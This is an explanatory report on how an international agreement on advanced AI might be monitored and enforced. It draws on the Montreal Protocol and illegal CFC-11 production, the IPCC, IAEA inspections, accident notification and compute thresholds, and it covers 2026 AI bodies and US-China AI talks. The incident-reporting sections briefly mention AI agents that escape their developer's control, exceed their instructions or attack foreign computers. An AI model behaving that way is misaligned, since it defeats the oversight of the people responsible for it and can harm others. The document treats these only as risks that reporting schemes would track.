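Every country has now ratified the protocol. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040, and over Antarctica around 2066. The Antarctic recovery would come nearly 80 years after the protocol because CFCs already in the air break down so slowly.

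### How the air exposed a violation

Production of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, was supposed to end worldwide by 2010, and countries reported that it had. In May 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and their colleagues reported that the gas's concentration in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not explain the increase, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

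The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam makers in China. It reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used wind records and measurements from the islands of Jeju in Korea and Hateruma in Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level.

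The monitoring worked without China's permission and despite false figures in the official reports, because CFC-11 has no natural source and any extra gas has to come from people. But the first public report came about five years after the new emissions started. Scientists also could not locate the rest of the increase with confidence, partly because much of the world has no monitoring station downwind.

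### How AI compares with CFCs

| Condition | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | Few frontier developers and makers of advanced chips, but anyone can copy a published model |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses within about ten years | Narrower systems for some uses, but none that matches a general model |
| Leading company's interest | DuPont could sell the substitutes | Safer developers might gain from strict rules, but AI is their main business |
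| Leading state's interest | The United States would gain even by acting alone | Governments disagree about the danger and fear falling behind |
| Trade as a penalty | Physical goods that customs officers could stop | Chips are physical goods, but software crosses borders easily |
| Help for poorer countries | Money for new equipment | Access to models, chips and expertise |
| Independent detection | Air samples showed illegal production | No trace that spreads around the world |

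A Dutch company, ASML, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments could deny these chips to a country that broke an agreement. But a trade penalty changes behaviour only if a country can avoid it by complying. The United States already restricts chip sales to China to preserve its own lead. Those controls would give China no reason to be careful if they would stay in place however it behaved.

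The biggest difference between limiting AI and phasing out CFCs is what countries would give up. Refrigerators work about as well without CFCs, but a government that limits AI may give up military strength and economic growth. An AI treaty would probably need to start with safeguards that require little sacrifice, such as protecting models from theft, and tighten later by a vote, as the Montreal Protocol did.

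### A scientific panel or an inspectorate

People who propose an international body for AI often have in mind either the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which do very different jobs.

The IPCC, created in 1988, does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review thousands of studies, and governments approve the summary line by line. Their approval makes the findings hard to disown later, but the process gives every government a chance to press for weaker wording. A similar panel for AI could detect a slow, diffuse harm better than any of the alternatives, because it could compare results from many countries and ask those countries to count in the same way. For example, it could find the decline among doctors described earlier, even though no single hospital noticed it.

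A scientific panel can take too long to report its findings. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, and developers would release and replace several generations of AI models in that time. Even correct findings can have little effect, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since the first IPCC report in 1990.

The IAEA checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare what they have, and inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples. The agency is tracking a physical quantity that it can measure. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

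Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency are good at checking the places they know about, but they can miss undeclared work. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme partly at the same site where inspectors were checking its declared material. The agency later obtained wider powers, but only in countries that accept them. It also can't punish violations itself, so it reports them to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

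An AI inspectorate could check a laboratory's security, read its test results and run its own tests. But AI has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors treat as roughly enough for a bomb, and a thief can copy a model without anything going missing. The nuclear treaty also requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. This exempts the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, so the nuclear system offers no precedent for inspecting the countries that would matter most. Inspectors would also miss most slow harms, because a laboratory can follow every rule while its product gradually erodes doctors' skills in other countries.

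### Incident reports and chip counts

Incident reporting is cheaper and less intrusive. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for about two days, until monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires countries to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border. A similar rule for AI could require countries to warn each other about a stolen model, an agent that had escaped its developer's control or a new method of attack.

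A government that expects to lose trade or prestige by reporting a threat will be tempted to delay. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa promptly announced a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. With AI, a government may also be unaware of a threat because the developer may not have told it.

Because a slow harm happens on no single date, countries would have to report figures regularly, such as the share of hospital diagnoses that doctors got wrong or the number of times AI agents exceeded their instructions per million tasks. A rise in these figures, however, could just mean that people had become better at noticing these problems.

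Verifying computing use would show who can build a dangerous model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 13,000 chips for 90 days if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 26 megawatts, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records could help find a site of that size, and inspectors could compare its chips with the manufacturers' sales records.

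Inspectors would need access to logs or special hardware to learn what the chips were doing, and the developer would worry about revealing its secrets. A developer could also split the work between several sites. The threshold would become outdated too. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, fewer than 500 chips could do the same job after three years.

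Counting chips gives an idea of how much AI the world is producing, but it doesn't show whether that AI is slowly harming people, just as counting CFC factories doesn't show the state of the ozone layer.

### International AI bodies in 2026

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. The members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and must produce a report every year, a much faster pace than the IPCC's. They were due to present the first report at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The panel can't inspect a company, demand data or tell a government what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

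The International AI Safety Report is a separate project that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. That edition covers slow harms as well as sudden ones. For example, it describes evidence that doctors became worse at finding tumours unaided after some months working with AI. The project also has no power to demand information, so it depends on published research and on what developers choose to disclose.

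National AI institutes do more of the testing. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched a network of them in 2024. It has run joint tests, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents in several languages, which help members check whether they get the same results from the same model. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The network could supply the common measurements an agreement would need, but it has no authority over developers, and China was not among its founding members.

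### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An agreement without China or the United States would leave out most of the leading developers. In September 2026, the two governments prepared for talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent due to lead the American side. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described these as their first official talks solely about AI since President Trump returned to office.

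Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the US president's preferred name for it. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

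Bessent has said that the U.S. and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

These details matter because a channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, even though the two countries had a telephone line for such occasions. Regular test messages and named officials on each side would make an unanswered call less likely, though they couldn't rule it out.

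Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America reported that Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the agreement.

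The incident channel could carry a warning about a stolen model or an agent attacking foreign computers. It would be little use against a harm that grows by a few per cent a year, because no single day's figures would justify an alert. The dialogue would work better for that problem if the two governments used it to exchange the same measurements every year, starting before the harm was obvious. They would also have to agree beforehand on the level of harm at which both would act, and neither has publicly proposed one.
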